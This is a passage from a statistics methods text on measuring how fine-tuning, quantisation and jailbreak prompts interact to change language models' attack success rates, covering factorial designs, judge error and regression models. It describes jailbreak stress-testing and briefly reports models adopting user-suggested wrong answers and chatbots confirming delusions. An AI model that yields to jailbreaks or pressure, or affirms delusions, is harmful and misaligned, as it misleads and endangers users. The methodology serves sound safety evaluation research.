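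A real safety experiment shows what can happen when the scale is not specified. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models about cancer treatments. They varied the treatment (established or alternative), the wording (for or against it) and the format (five questions in one conversation, or five separate prompts). Some combinations of treatment and wording agreed with the medical evidence, while others contradicted it by promoting an alternative treatment or casting doubt on an established one. The table gives the share of unsafe results.

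| Framing of the questions | Separate prompts | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the evidence | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| Contradicts the evidence | 21.2% | 8.1% |

From the published counts, the interaction contrast is −7.0 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −13 to −1 if all conversations are independent. The true interval is probably wider, because conversations with the same model resemble each other. On the odds scale the interaction is positive, since misleading framing multiplied the odds of an unsafe result by about 3.0 with separate prompts and 4.0 in one conversation. The researchers' logistic regression found no significant interaction (p = 0.57). Anyone who chose the scale after seeing these figures could report either result.

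The planned test must also test the interaction itself. Jadhav and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's best single-instruction prompt, which solved 82.9% of problems, with its worst triple combination, which solved 73.2% (p = 0.004). That comparison shows that two cells differ, but testing an interaction requires at least four. Picking the best and worst cells after seeing the results also makes the gap look larger than it is.

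The plan should specify what would count as no interaction, since a non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small. Kaya, for example, called two builds equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lay within 5 points of zero, and the same rule works for an interaction contrast.

### Filling the eight cells

The researcher pairs each harmful request with one jailbreak version. All four builds receive both the plain and jailbreak versions, so the same underlying requests appear in all eight cells. If the plain and jailbreak lists contained different requests, as they did in Pandey and colleagues' study, the contrast would also include any difference in how the builds handle those topics.

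The original and fine-tuned models are then quantised with the same method, settings and calibration text. All four builds should run in the same software, with the same chat template, sampling settings and reply length limit. Otherwise a change of software or hardware can be mistaken for an effect of quantisation, which is one of the problems with Kumar and colleagues' comparison.

Order matters only for builds that are both fine-tuned and quantised, so comparing orders adds just one build to the existing four. This fifth build is quantised first and then fine-tuned, and it adds two cells, for a total of ten. Merging the adapter and quantising again would add a sixth build and bring the total to twelve cells.

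### What cheaper designs lose

An experiment that changes one factor at a time measures only p000, p100, p010 and p001. Every interaction contrast contains at least one cell with two changes, so the researcher cannot estimate any interaction from these four rates, however many requests the experiment uses.

A half-fraction also uses four cells but chooses them so that each change is present in two and absent in two. There are two ways to do this:

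- p100, p010, p001 and p111
- p000, p110, p101 and p011

Either set seems to give the average effect of each change, but that estimate also contains the interaction between the other two. Suppose fine-tuning has no effect at all. With or without it, the ASR is 5% for plain requests at full precision, 10% with quantisation, 20% with a jailbreak prompt and 45% with both. The first set then gives

apparent effect of fine-tuning = (p100 + p111)/2 − (p010 + p001)/2 = (5 + 45)/2 − (10 + 20)/2 = +10 points

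The second set gives

apparent effect of fine-tuning = (p110 + p101)/2 − (p000 + p011)/2 = (10 + 20)/2 − (5 + 45)/2 = −10 points

Both answers are wrong and come entirely from the 20-point interaction between quantisation and the jailbreak prompt. Statisticians call two effects aliased if a design cannot separate them. In these half-fractions, fine-tuning is aliased with the quantisation–jailbreak interaction, quantisation with the fine-tuning–jailbreak interaction, and the jailbreak prompt with the fine-tuning–quantisation interaction. *The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments*, a review of methods in tissue engineering, therefore restricts fractional designs to cases in which interactions are negligible compared with the main effects, which an experimenter studying interactions cannot assume.

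The half-fraction also saves little work. Either set of cells requires all four builds, so the researcher still has to do all the training and quantisation, and only halves the number of replies to collect.

Fractional factorial designs make more sense with more factors. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, a protocol for an HIV care trial, tests 16 of the 32 combinations of five components. Each main effect is then aliased only with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction with a three-way one. A safety researcher could use the same design by adding sampling temperature and key-value cache precision to fine-tuning, quantisation and jailbreak prompts. But the three-way interaction between the original factors would then be aliased with the two-way interaction between temperature and cache precision, so the researcher would need good reason to think the two-way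 interaction is close to zero.

### Controls

A null build is a copy that the researcher expects to have the same safety rate as the model it was made from, like Kaya's 8-bit builds. To check an interaction, the researcher needs 8-bit copies of both the original and the fine-tuned model, which give a contrast that should be near zero. If the 4-bit contrast is −6 points and the 8-bit contrast is −5, the cause is probably something the 4-bit and 8-bit builds share, such as the conversion software, rather than coarse rounding.

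To control for the interaction, the researcher can add matched weight noise to both the original and the fine-tuned weights. Kaya used this noise on models without fine-tuning. If the noise produces the same contrast between the two models as quantisation does, fine-tuning has probably made the model more sensitive to disturbances in general. If it doesn't, the particular rounding error explains the interaction. The test requires several random draws of the noise.

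Fine-tuning on neutral data separates the effect of the training set's content from the effect of training itself. The researcher repeats the run with the same number of steps, learning rate and adapter size, but uses data unrelated to safety or the model's own answers to the same questions. The comparison is fair only if both runs change the weights by about the same amount.

Jailbreak prompts also need a control for length, because they are usually longer than the plain requests. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their prompts, which grew longer as they added instructions. Padding each plain request with harmless text to match the length of the jailbreak prompt would show how much of the effect is due to length.

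### Why fine-tuning runs are the replicates

A researcher who fine-tunes one model on a dataset and tests it with 10,000 prompts gets a precise measurement of that model's safety. This may be enough for someone who plans to deploy that exact model. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of fine-tuning on that dataset, because another run with a different random seed might have produced a safer or less safe model.

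*Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* defines the experimental unit as the smallest object that a researcher can randomly and independently assign to a treatment. For claims about fine-tuning, the unit is the training run, because the training data are assigned to a model. The model's replies are only measurements of that unit, and *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* calls such measurements observational units. For claims about jailbreak wording, the request is a valid unit, because each request can appear in either wording.

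Biologists often replicate the wrong unit. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. Only 22% replicated the right unit, while 46% counted measurements that were not independent as if they were separate subjects, a mistake called pseudoreplication. The other 32% gave too little information to tell. Treating 10,000 replies from one fine-tuned model as 10,000 independent tests of fine-tuning is also pseudoreplication.

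The nine-point range between seeds in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that figure and a true ASR near 25%, the standard error of the average ASR after fine-tuning would be:

| Design | Total replies | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run, 1,000 requests | 1,000 | 4.2 |
| One run, 10,000 requests | 10,000 | 4.0 |
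| Five runs, 200 different requests each | 1,000 | 2.3 |

Increasing the number of requests from 1,000 to 10,000 in a single run hardly reduces the standard error, while spreading the same 1,000 replies over five runs nearly halves it. With 10,000 requests and one run, the usual formula for a percentage would give a standard error of only 0.4 points, which is too low because the formula leaves out variation between runs.

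The interaction contrast may need fewer runs than these figures suggest. If the researcher quantises every fine-tuned model, much of the variation between seeds cancels out, as it does between plain and jailbreak prompts sent to the same model. It does not cancel if the quantised models come from separate QLoRA runs. If the contrast still varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 5-point interaction with 80% power takes about eight runs, or about four if the standard deviation is 2 points. Both estimates assume enough requests to make the remaining noise small.

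Eight fine-tuning runs, each with a quantised copy, would give 16 builds, and the original model and its quantised copy bring the total to 18. Sending 440 requests in two versions to every build produces 15,840 replies, fewer than the 20,000 from two runs with 10,000 replies each. The conclusion would still apply only to one base model and one dataset. A claim about fine-tuning in general needs several datasets, and a claim about GPTQ or AWQ needs several samples of calibration text. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* includes repeated runs but loaded every model in four bits, so it cannot show how quantisation and fine-tuning interact.

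### Fixed prompts and adapted prompts

When every build is tested with the same prompts, the contrast estimates how the changes to the model alter its replies to those prompts. If the prompts are instead adapted to each build, it estimates how the changes alter the success of an attacker who has access to that build and puts in a given amount of effort. These estimates can differ because quantisation might stop one prompt from working without making it harder to find another that does.

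Prompts that somebody optimised on one of the four builds are unsuitable as a fixed set. Suppose that an attacker who adapts to each build succeeds 40% of the time against all four, so neither fine-tuning nor quantisation matters. The researcher adapts prompts to the original and reuses them on the other three, where only 30% succeed because the prompts suit those builds less well. The contrast between fine-tuning and quantisation is then

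30 − 30 − 30 + 40 = +10 points

Prompts developed on the original model can make fine-tuning and quantisation each appear protective when used alone, and make the two appear to interact, even if all four builds are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues would call these prompts a direct attack on the original model and a transfer attack on the other three builds. Prompts written by hand or developed on an unrelated model avoid this imbalance. A researcher with the resources for a second test could add prompts adapted to each build and report the two results separately.

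Adaptive search and repeated sampling must each have the same budget in every cell. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison that counted one method as successful if any of 392 replies succeeded, but gave the other method only one reply. In their tests of Llama 2 chat models, the ASR for a single reply stayed near 20% at almost all sampling settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

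Using the same number of attempts in every condition can still create an interaction. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful with neither change, 2% with either one alone and 3% with both, which is exactly additive. If the researcher samples 50 independent replies per request and counts the request as a success when any of them is harmful, the ASRs become 39.5%, 63.6%, 63.6% and 78.2%. The contrast is then −9.5 points instead of zero. The per-reply rate and the any-of-50 rate are both legitimate measures, but the researcher needs to specify in the plan which one the experiment will use.

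### How many requests

For a contrast that adds and subtracts k independent cells, the number of requests per cell is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × k × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical ASR and d is the effect to detect. The constant 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With p = 0.25 and d = 0.05, the formula gives the middle column below.

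| Quantity to estimate | Requests per cell, independent cells | Requests per cell, same requests in every cell |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two cells (k = 2) | 1,180 | 560 |
| Two-way contrast (k = 4) | 2,350 | 1,120 |
| Three-way contrast (k = 8) | 4,700 | 2,250 |

Each step doubles the number of requests needed per cell because the contrast includes the chance error of twice as many cells. Detecting an effect half as large, 2.5 points, would take four times as many requests in every case. If the fine-tuning–quantisation contrast can be averaged over both kinds of prompt, all eight cells contribute and 1,180 independent requests per cell are enough. However, that average can hide a three-way interaction, because opposite contrasts on plain and jailbreak prompts would cancel.

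The last column shows how pairing helps. Some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard, and this variation drops out when the researcher subtracts two verdicts on the same request. How much it helps depends on the share of requests whose verdict changes between two builds. At an ASR of 25%, unrelated verdicts would differ 37.5% of the time. In two of Kaya's three models, 4-bit quantisation changed about 18%, and the column uses that figure. For a difference between two cells,

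n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share changed − d²) / d²

The two-way contrast compares the effect of quantisation in the fine-tuned model with its effect in the original. Only verdicts that change with quantisation add noise, so it doesn't matter that fine-tuning may change many more. The calculation assumes that quantisation's changes to the two models' verdicts are unrelated, so it adds the 18% for the original to the 18% for the fine-tuned model. If quantisation changed 30% of the fine-tuned model's verdicts instead, the requirement would rise from 1,120 to about 1,500.

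Existing lists are shorter than this. With the 440 basic requests in SORRY-Bench and the same 18%, the smallest effect detectable with 80% power is about 8 points for a two-way contrast and 11 for a three-way contrast. Merging several benchmarks would help if the researcher removes near-duplicates, since two versions of the same request do not count as two requests. These figures cover only the chance error from the choice of requests, so the experiment still needs several fine-tuning runs.

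### Judge error that looks like an interaction

An automatic judge can miss harmful replies and can flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity, S, is the share of harmful replies it catches, and its false-positive rate, F, is the share of harmless replies it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the ASR that such a judge will report on average:

measured ASR = S × true ASR + F × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose that fine-tuning and quantisation each add 10 points to the true ASR and do not interact. Suppose also that the judge never flags a harmless reply, but misses a larger share of the harmful replies from the build with both changes, perhaps because those replies are short and poorly written.

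| Build | True ASR | Sensitivity | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 0.9 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned | 20% | 0.9 | 18% |
| Quantised | 20% | 0.9 | 18% |
| Fine-tuned and quantised | 30% | 0.6 | 18% |

The true contrast is zero, but the measured one is 18 − 18 − 18 + 9 = −9 points. Testing more requests would narrow the confidence interval around −9 without moving the estimate towards zero.

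If the judge's sensitivity S and false-positive rate F are the same in every cell, the measured contrast is the true contrast multiplied by S − F. Uniform errors can therefore shrink an additive interaction but can't create one. They can create an interaction on other scales. For example, with true rates of 2%, 4%, 4% and 8%, the risk ratios multiply exactly, so the risk-ratio measure of interaction is 1. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the measured rates would be 6.7%, 8.4%, 8.4% and 11.8%, and the measure would rise to 1.12.

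A judge can be equally accurate on two systems but make different kinds of errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured ASR is 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more harmful replies from the first and flags more harmless ones from the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and jailbreak method.

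*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that judge errors vary between such combinations. Human labellers rated 6,642 replies from four models under five ways of prompting. On replies to plain requests, one widely used judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model. These figures come from samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, all of which another judge had flagged as harmful. The samples exclude obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, so the figures probably understate accuracy across all replies. The gap between the two models is more relevant here, because gaps of this kind between cells create false interactions.

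The human-labelled sample has to include replies that the judge passed as safe, from every cell. In the worked example, every reply the judge flagged was harmful, in all four builds, and its errors were harmful replies it missed, so labelling only flagged replies would not have exposed the problem. To limit the work, Kaya labelled all the pairs on which the judge's two verdicts differed, plus a random sample of the rest, and then weighted the results.

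The labellers should not know which build produced a reply. They should see the plain request and the reply, in random order, without the jailbreak wording, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Blinding is never complete, because the style of some replies will still reveal their origin. The instructions also need to specify how to label difficult cases, such as a reply that agrees to help but gives useless information. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted these as harmful, but a rubric that scores specificity might not.

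With these labels, the researcher can correct the measured rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's errors from a human-labelled calibration set and adjusts for them. Rearranging the formula above gives

true ASR = (measured ASR − F) / (S − F)

In the cell with both changes, dividing the measured 18% by the sensitivity of 0.6 recovers the true 30%. The correction has to use each cell's own error rates. If it used the average sensitivity over all harmful replies in the example, about 0.79, the false interaction would grow from −9 to about −11 points.

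Separate corrections need many human labels. If the researcher estimates the 0.6 from 50 harmful replies, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.74, and the corrected ASR could be from 24% to 39%. With 400 harmful replies, the range narrows to about 28% to 33%. Using several judges can't replace human labels, because the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

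### Incoherent replies and over-refusal

A build with both changes is the most likely to produce broken text, so the labels need a category for incoherent replies. Suppose that 18% of its replies are harmful, 40% are incoherent and the rest are safe. Its ASR is 18% of all replies but 30% of coherent ones. The first figure describes what users would encounter. The second may better measure how readily the build complies with harmful requests, but it depends on which requests got a coherent answer, and these may differ between cells. Reporting the share of incoherent replies in each cell lets readers calculate both figures.

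Missing replies cause the same difficulty. Kouzy and colleagues planned 1,680 conversations and excluded 408 because a reply failed or was cut off. Only 38 of the 120 conversations with DeepSeek R1 Distill remained, and it had the highest unsafe rate of any model, at 36.8%. Its rate over all 120 could have been anywhere from 12% to 80%, depending on the outcomes of the other 82. In a factorial experiment, such losses bias the contrast if they are more common in some cells than in others. The researcher can rerun failed requests with the same settings and, if some still fail, calculate the contrast twice, counting the missing replies first as safe and then as harmful.

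The experiment should also measure over-refusal as a second outcome, with its own eight cells. All four builds receive harmless requests, once in plain words and once in the style of the jailbreak prompts. Suppose fine-tuning and quantisation together lower the ASR on jailbreak prompts by more than expected. If they also raise refusals of harmless requests in the same style by more than expected, the likely cause is a general tendency to refuse, like the one Kaya observed in the 4-bit Llama. If over-refusal stays the same and the replies remain coherent, the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

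## Statistical models for combined effects

An experiment with all eight cells produces one verdict for each combination of request, build and wording. A researcher can estimate an interaction from these verdicts by subtraction. Regression is useful when the experiment covers several fine-tuning runs, base models or bit widths, or when the researcher wants to estimate the interaction on another scale.

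### The direct estimate

When every request goes to every build, each request has its own interaction contrast. For fine-tuning and quantisation, it is

dᵢ = yᵢ11 − yᵢ10 − yᵢ01 + yᵢ00

where y is 1 if that build gave a harmful reply to request i and 0 if it did not. The average of d is the contrast between the four rates, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of requests.

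Suppose 400 requests give rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%, with d equal to +1 for 60 requests, −1 for 40 and 0 for the rest. The contrast is +5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 9.9. Treating the four cells as separate samples ignores the pairing and would give a wider interval, from −1.6 to 11.6.

A bootstrap gives a similar interval without assuming a normal distribution. The researcher draws 400 requests at random with replacement, keeps all the verdicts for each request together, and recalculates the contrast. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The same draws also give intervals for risk ratios, odds ratios or the three-way contrast. If the experiment includes several fine-tuning runs, the researcher resamples the runs too, keeping each with its quantised copy.

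Resampling individual replies instead of whole requests can make a result look too certain. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether earlier verdicts in a conversation bias a language model acting as a judge. On content moderation, a test that treated all observations as independent gave a highly significant result (p below 10⁻⁷ after correction). When Temkit resampled whole items, the interval for the effect size ran from −0.23 to +0.01, which includes zero.

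That part of the study had only 21 test items, and the bootstrap can be unreliable with so few. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) draws on simulations to warn against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses an interval to suit the sample size and type of data, and reports no statistics below 15 items.

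### Logistic regression with interaction terms

Logistic regression describes the log-odds of a harmful reply as a sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_F·F + β_Q·Q + β_J·J + β_FQ·FQ + β_FJ·FJ + β_QJ·QJ + β_FQJ·FQJ

F, Q and J equal 1 when fine-tuning, quantisation and the jailbreak prompt, respectively, are present, and 0 otherwise. The model has eight coefficients for the eight combinations of these values, so it reproduces the observed rates exactly.

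- exp(β_Q) is the odds ratio for quantising the original model, measured on plain requests. It is not the average effect of quantisation across the experiment.
- exp(β_FQ) is the odds ratio for quantising the fine-tuned model divided by the odds ratio for quantising the original, again on plain requests.
- exp(β_FQJ) is that ratio of odds ratios on jailbreak prompts divided by the same ratio on plain requests.

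The quantity exp(β_FQ) is a ratio of two odds ratios. Researchers often read it as a single odds ratio, but Norton, Wang and Ai show in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that this is wrong. In the example, quantisation multiplies the odds by 2.11 in the original model and by 1.89 in the fine-tuned one. The ratio is 0.89, so its logarithm, β_FQ, is −0.11.

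To return to percentage points, the researcher adds up the coefficients for each cell and converts the total with F(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ):

contrast = F(β₀ + β_F + β_Q + β_FQ) − F(β₀ + β_F) − F(β₀ + β_Q) + F(β₀)

With β₀ = −2.94, β_F = 1.21, β_Q = 0.75 and β_FQ = −0.11, this gives 25 − 15 − 10 + 5 = +5 points. If the regression includes other variables, such as the topic of the request, the researcher predicts a probability for every request in all four cells, averages within each cell and then does the same calculation with the averages. Norton and colleagues calculate the standard error with the delta method, which derives it from the uncertainty in the coefficients. Bootstrapping the whole procedure also gives a standard error.

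### Why the sign can differ

The coefficient in this example is negative and the contrast is positive, although both describe the same four rates. Ai and Norton (2003) drew economists' attention to this problem in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*. They found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in these models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

As with refusal margins, the discrepancy arises because an equal change in log-odds moves the ASR most when the ASR is near 50%. In the table, every interaction coefficient is zero, so quantisation always multiplies the odds by 2.11, fine-tuning by 3.35, and the jailbreak prompt by 19.

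| | Neither change | Quantised | Fine-tuned | Both | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 5.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 27.1% | +7.1 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 50.0% | 67.9% | 77.0% | 87.6% | −7.3 |

A researcher who measured effects in percentage points would find super-additive effects on plain requests, sub-additive effects on jailbreak prompts and a three-way contrast of −14.4 points, but would find no interactions if they fitted a logistic regression to the same data.

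Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, calls an interaction "mechanical" where it comes from the shape of the logistic curve and "conceptual" where one variable changes the influence of another. He recommends the contrast for applied questions, such as how many students will get an A, and the coefficient when the outcome is a proxy for something unobserved, such as how engaged the students are. By the same reasoning, a safety study would use the contrast when counting harmful replies and the coefficient when studying a model's disposition to refuse.

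This advice works only if the logistic curve is the right link between the hidden quantity and the outcome. A probit regression, which uses the normal curve from the refusal-margin example, gives an interaction coefficient of almost exactly zero for the same rates. Four rates cannot show which curve is correct, so a small coefficient such as −0.11 is poor evidence of a conceptual interaction.

Researchers also disagree about how to summarise contrasts that vary. Ai and Norton's method calculates the interaction effect for each observation, and researchers commonly report the average. Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, argues that statistical tests of such effects are not necessarily informative and suggests other ways to examine them. In the table above, the average contrast is about zero, which describes neither kind of prompt. Reporting a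 separate contrast for each kind avoids this problem.

### A factorial study with clustered errors

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) used logistic regression in a factorial experiment on factual accuracy. The researchers gave six language models about 30,000 multiple-choice questions with 32 versions of the surrounding prompt. One factor was the system instruction, which stressed either truth or pleasing the user. The other four were manipulative styles, such as insults or a demand to accept the user's version of reality. In one part of the experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and the researchers recorded whether the model adopted it.

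Each question appears in all 32 versions, so its results are correlated. To allow for this, the researchers used standard errors clustered by question. This method adds up each question's contributions to the estimate and measures how much the totals vary between questions. It affects only the estimated uncertainty of the coefficients, not their values.

The size of the coefficients depends on how the researchers coded the factors. An and colleagues used −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, so each main effect is an average over both settings of the other factors. With this coding, switching a factor on multiplies the odds by exp(2β), and the ratio of odds ratios for an interaction is exp(4β).

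For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coefficient for the demand to accept the user's reality was +0.10 and not significant, while the coefficient for its interaction with the system instruction was −0.54. These coefficients imply that the demand multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 when the system instruction favoured truth and by 0.42 when it favoured pleasing the user. This is a crossover interaction, and from the main effect alone the demand would seem to have hardly mattered.

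The regression includes interactions between the system instruction and each style, but none between styles. Its coefficients therefore cannot show whether insults and the demand reinforce each other, although the full factorial data could.

The effect of a style also changed direction between language models. Orders to obey raised accuracy in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max but lowered it in GPT-5 and three open Qwen3 models. Clustering by question does not account for this variation, because the researchers fitted a separate regression to each language model.

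### Random effects for requests, base models and runs

A mixed-effects regression describes that variation directly. For request i, base model m and fine-tuning run r, a simple version is

log-odds = eight fixed terms + aᵢ + bₘ + cᵣ·F + vₘ·FQ + wᵣ·FQ

The random intercepts a and b account for some requests being easier to refuse and some base models being safer, while c accounts for fine-tuning doing more damage in some runs. The random slopes v and w allow the interaction between fine-tuning and quantisation to differ between base models and between runs. The regression estimates how widely each of these terms varies, usually assuming a normal distribution. Requests are crossed with runs, meaning every request goes to every run. A fuller version also allows the effects of quantisation and jailbreak wording to differ between requests.

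Leaving out the run-specific slope understates the uncertainty in the interaction estimate. If two fine-tuning runs, each tested on thousands of requests, give interaction contrasts of +1 and +9 points, a regression without the slope might report +5 ± 2. That interval accounts only for variation between requests. Treating each run as a single observation gives a 95% interval of 5 ± 51.

Temkit shows the same problem with repeated items. One comparison tested whether biased history had a different effect when it agreed with the correct verdict than when it contradicted that verdict. Treating every observation as independent gave a t-statistic of 20.9 and a p-value below 10⁻⁹². Using one paired difference for each of the 63 items gave a t-statistic of 3.9 and a p-value below 0.001. The effect was still significant, but the first analysis greatly exaggerated the evidence because the items differed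 in how strongly they responded.

A rough formula shows how much information repeated items provide:

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Here k is the number of observations per item, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variance that lies between items. With 133 observations per item and an ICC of only 0.066, Temkit estimates that 8,387 observations were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. The formula applies to an overall average. It can underestimate the effective sample size for a difference within items, where some of the shared variation cancels.

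Researchers sometimes include random intercepts but leave out relevant slopes. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) studied six chatbots in simulated conversations with distressed users, using regressions with random intercepts for the simulated user and the conversation. The published formula gives each chatbot its own baseline but not its own response to delusional content. With delusional content, the share of turns that confirmed a delusion ranged from under 5% to 61% between chatbots, but without it the share was below 6% for all six. An interaction between chatbot and content would have directly tested whether the effect of delusional content differed between chatbots.

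When converting the results of a mixed logistic regression to percentages, the researcher also has to average the predicted probabilities over requests, not set the random effects to zero. Suppose that the log-odds of a harmful reply have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2 across requests. Setting the random effects to zero gives 1.8%, which is the probability for a typical request. The average over all requests is about 7%, because a few requests with much higher log-odds produce most of the harmful replies.

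### Other regressions for the same rates

A linear probability regression models the rate itself, so its interaction coefficient is the contrast in percentage points. A log-binomial regression models the logarithm of the rate, and exponentiating its interaction coefficient gives a ratio of risk ratios. The table shows four regressions fitted to the same rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%.

| Regression | Interaction coefficient | Meaning |
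|---|---|---|
| Linear probability | +0.05 | 5 points above the additive prediction |
| Log-binomial | −0.18 | Risk ratio for quantisation is 0.83 times as large after fine-tuning |
| Logistic | −0.11 | Odds ratio for quantisation is 0.89 times as large after fine-tuning |
| Probit | 0.00 | No interaction on a normally distributed margin |

Linear probability regression is the simplest choice when each factor is either present or absent. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its rate, so the standard errors should allow for unequal variance as well as repeated requests. With continuous variables, the regression can predict rates below 0% or above 100%. Simonsohn adds that using linear probability regression to avoid the sign problem only hides it, since the coefficient still includes the mechanical part.

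Log-binomial regression has a similar limit at 100%, and fitting often fails when rates are high, as they are with many jailbreak prompts. Poisson regression with robust standard errors estimates the same ratios and usually fits without difficulty, although it too can predict rates above 100%.

### Cells with no harmful replies

Logistic regression breaks down when safety-trained models refuse every plain request, as they often do. The log-odds are minus infinity at a 0% rate and plus infinity at 100%, so software returns an enormous coefficient with an even larger standard error, or fails to converge. In Aquilina and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never enabled harm under the baseline instructions, a rate of 0%.

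A common remedy for zero counts is to add 0.5 to the counts of harmful and safe replies in each cell. Firth's penalised likelihood extends this idea to larger regressions and gives the same answer for a simple four-cell table. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the original model gives no harmful replies, the quantised model gives 2, the fine-tuned model gives 15, and the model with both changes gives 25. The ratio of odds ratios is 0.37 after adding 0.5 to each count, but 0.09 after adding 0.1.

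The data barely constrain the ratio, since the 95% interval around 0.37 runs from about 0.02 to 8 if the cells are independent. The contrast in percentage points is +8 and needs no correction, so it makes a better main result. To estimate the interaction on the odds scale, the researcher needs more requests, or requests that the original model sometimes answers. A Bayesian regression with a prior that rules out implausibly large effects also gives finite estimates, but the prior will influence them.

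### Bit width and training steps as doses

An experiment with six bit widths and five lengths of training has 30 cells and 20 separate interaction contrasts. A dose regression can replace these contrasts with one coefficient:

log-odds = β₀ + β_F·t + β_Q·q + β_FQ·tq

Here t measures the amount of fine-tuning and q the amount of quantisation. Each extra unit of fine-tuning multiplies the odds ratio for one unit of quantisation by exp(β_FQ). If t is the logarithm of the number of fine-tuning steps, the researcher has to add 1 to that number before taking the logarithm, because the model has zero steps before fine-tuning and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

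As with Loewe additivity, the result depends on whether q is the number of bits removed or the variance of the rounding error. Researchers can fit the model with each definition and compare how well the two versions predict results at a bit width left out of the fit.

Straight lines also fit poorly where damage is sudden. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-9B lost 91.8% of its refusals with a two-bit cache but 0.8% with a three-bit cache. A straight line between four bits and two would predict a loss of about 46% at three bits. Giving each bit width its own coefficient avoids this error, and a smooth curve is a compromise if there are enough bit widths to fit one.

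A factor can have an effect even when its slope is flat. Temkit varied the length of biased conversation history from 5 to 50 turns and found a slope close to zero. The history did bias verdicts, but most of the effect had already appeared by 5 turns, the shortest length tested. Fine-tuning could show a similar pattern. One of Guo and colleagues' safety-trained models had an ASR of 85.7% after 100 examples and 74.8% after 5,000. Measuring only those two points would suggest that more fine-tuning makes the model safer. The design therefore needs to include low doses and an untreated model.

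### Item response models

Two builds can have the same ASR but fail on different requests. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, separates the ability of the person taking a test from the difficulty of each question. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied it to safety tests in ten languages:

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

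σ is the logistic curve that converts log-odds to a probability. The other symbols are:

- θⱼ, the general safety of language model j
- δⱼL, how much safer that model is in language L than in English
- βᵢ, how hard prompt i is to handle safely in English
- γL, the extra difficulty of language L for all models and prompts
- τᵢL, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language
- αᵢ, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

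The study collected 1.9 million replies from 61 configurations of 16 base models, using 315 prompts in each language and ten replies per prompt. Of the configurations, 22 were least safe in English, a pattern that a single ASR would hide. The prompt-specific term τ also exposed errors in the test, such as a translation that changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car".

Adding the prompt-specific terms, τ, raised the regression's AUC from 0.888 to 0.940 when Zhang and colleagues tested it on a held-out random fifth of the data. AUC is the chance that the regression ranks a randomly chosen safe reply above a randomly chosen unsafe one. But for a model family that was absent from the fit, the average safety rate for each prompt and language was a better predictor (AUC 0.863) than the full regression (0.834).

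To study combined changes, a researcher could replace the language with the build b, and split the prompt-specific term into separate parts:

τᵢb = τᵢF·F + τᵢQ·Q + τᵢFQ·FQ

The last part is an interaction for one request. It is positive if the fine-tuned and quantised build handles that request less safely than expected from its overall safety and the two separate effects. The term γ, split in the same way, would measure the general interaction. These terms describe interaction on the scale inside the square brackets. The same shift on that scale changes the log-odds by different amounts for different prompts, because α ranged from 0.27 to 8.11 in Zhang and colleagues' data.

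The data cannot separate γ from τ without further assumptions, because adding 0.3 to every τ for a build and subtracting 0.3 from its γ leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed similar in every language and held their τ close to zero. They also used a horseshoe prior, which pulls most τ values towards zero but lets a few stay large.

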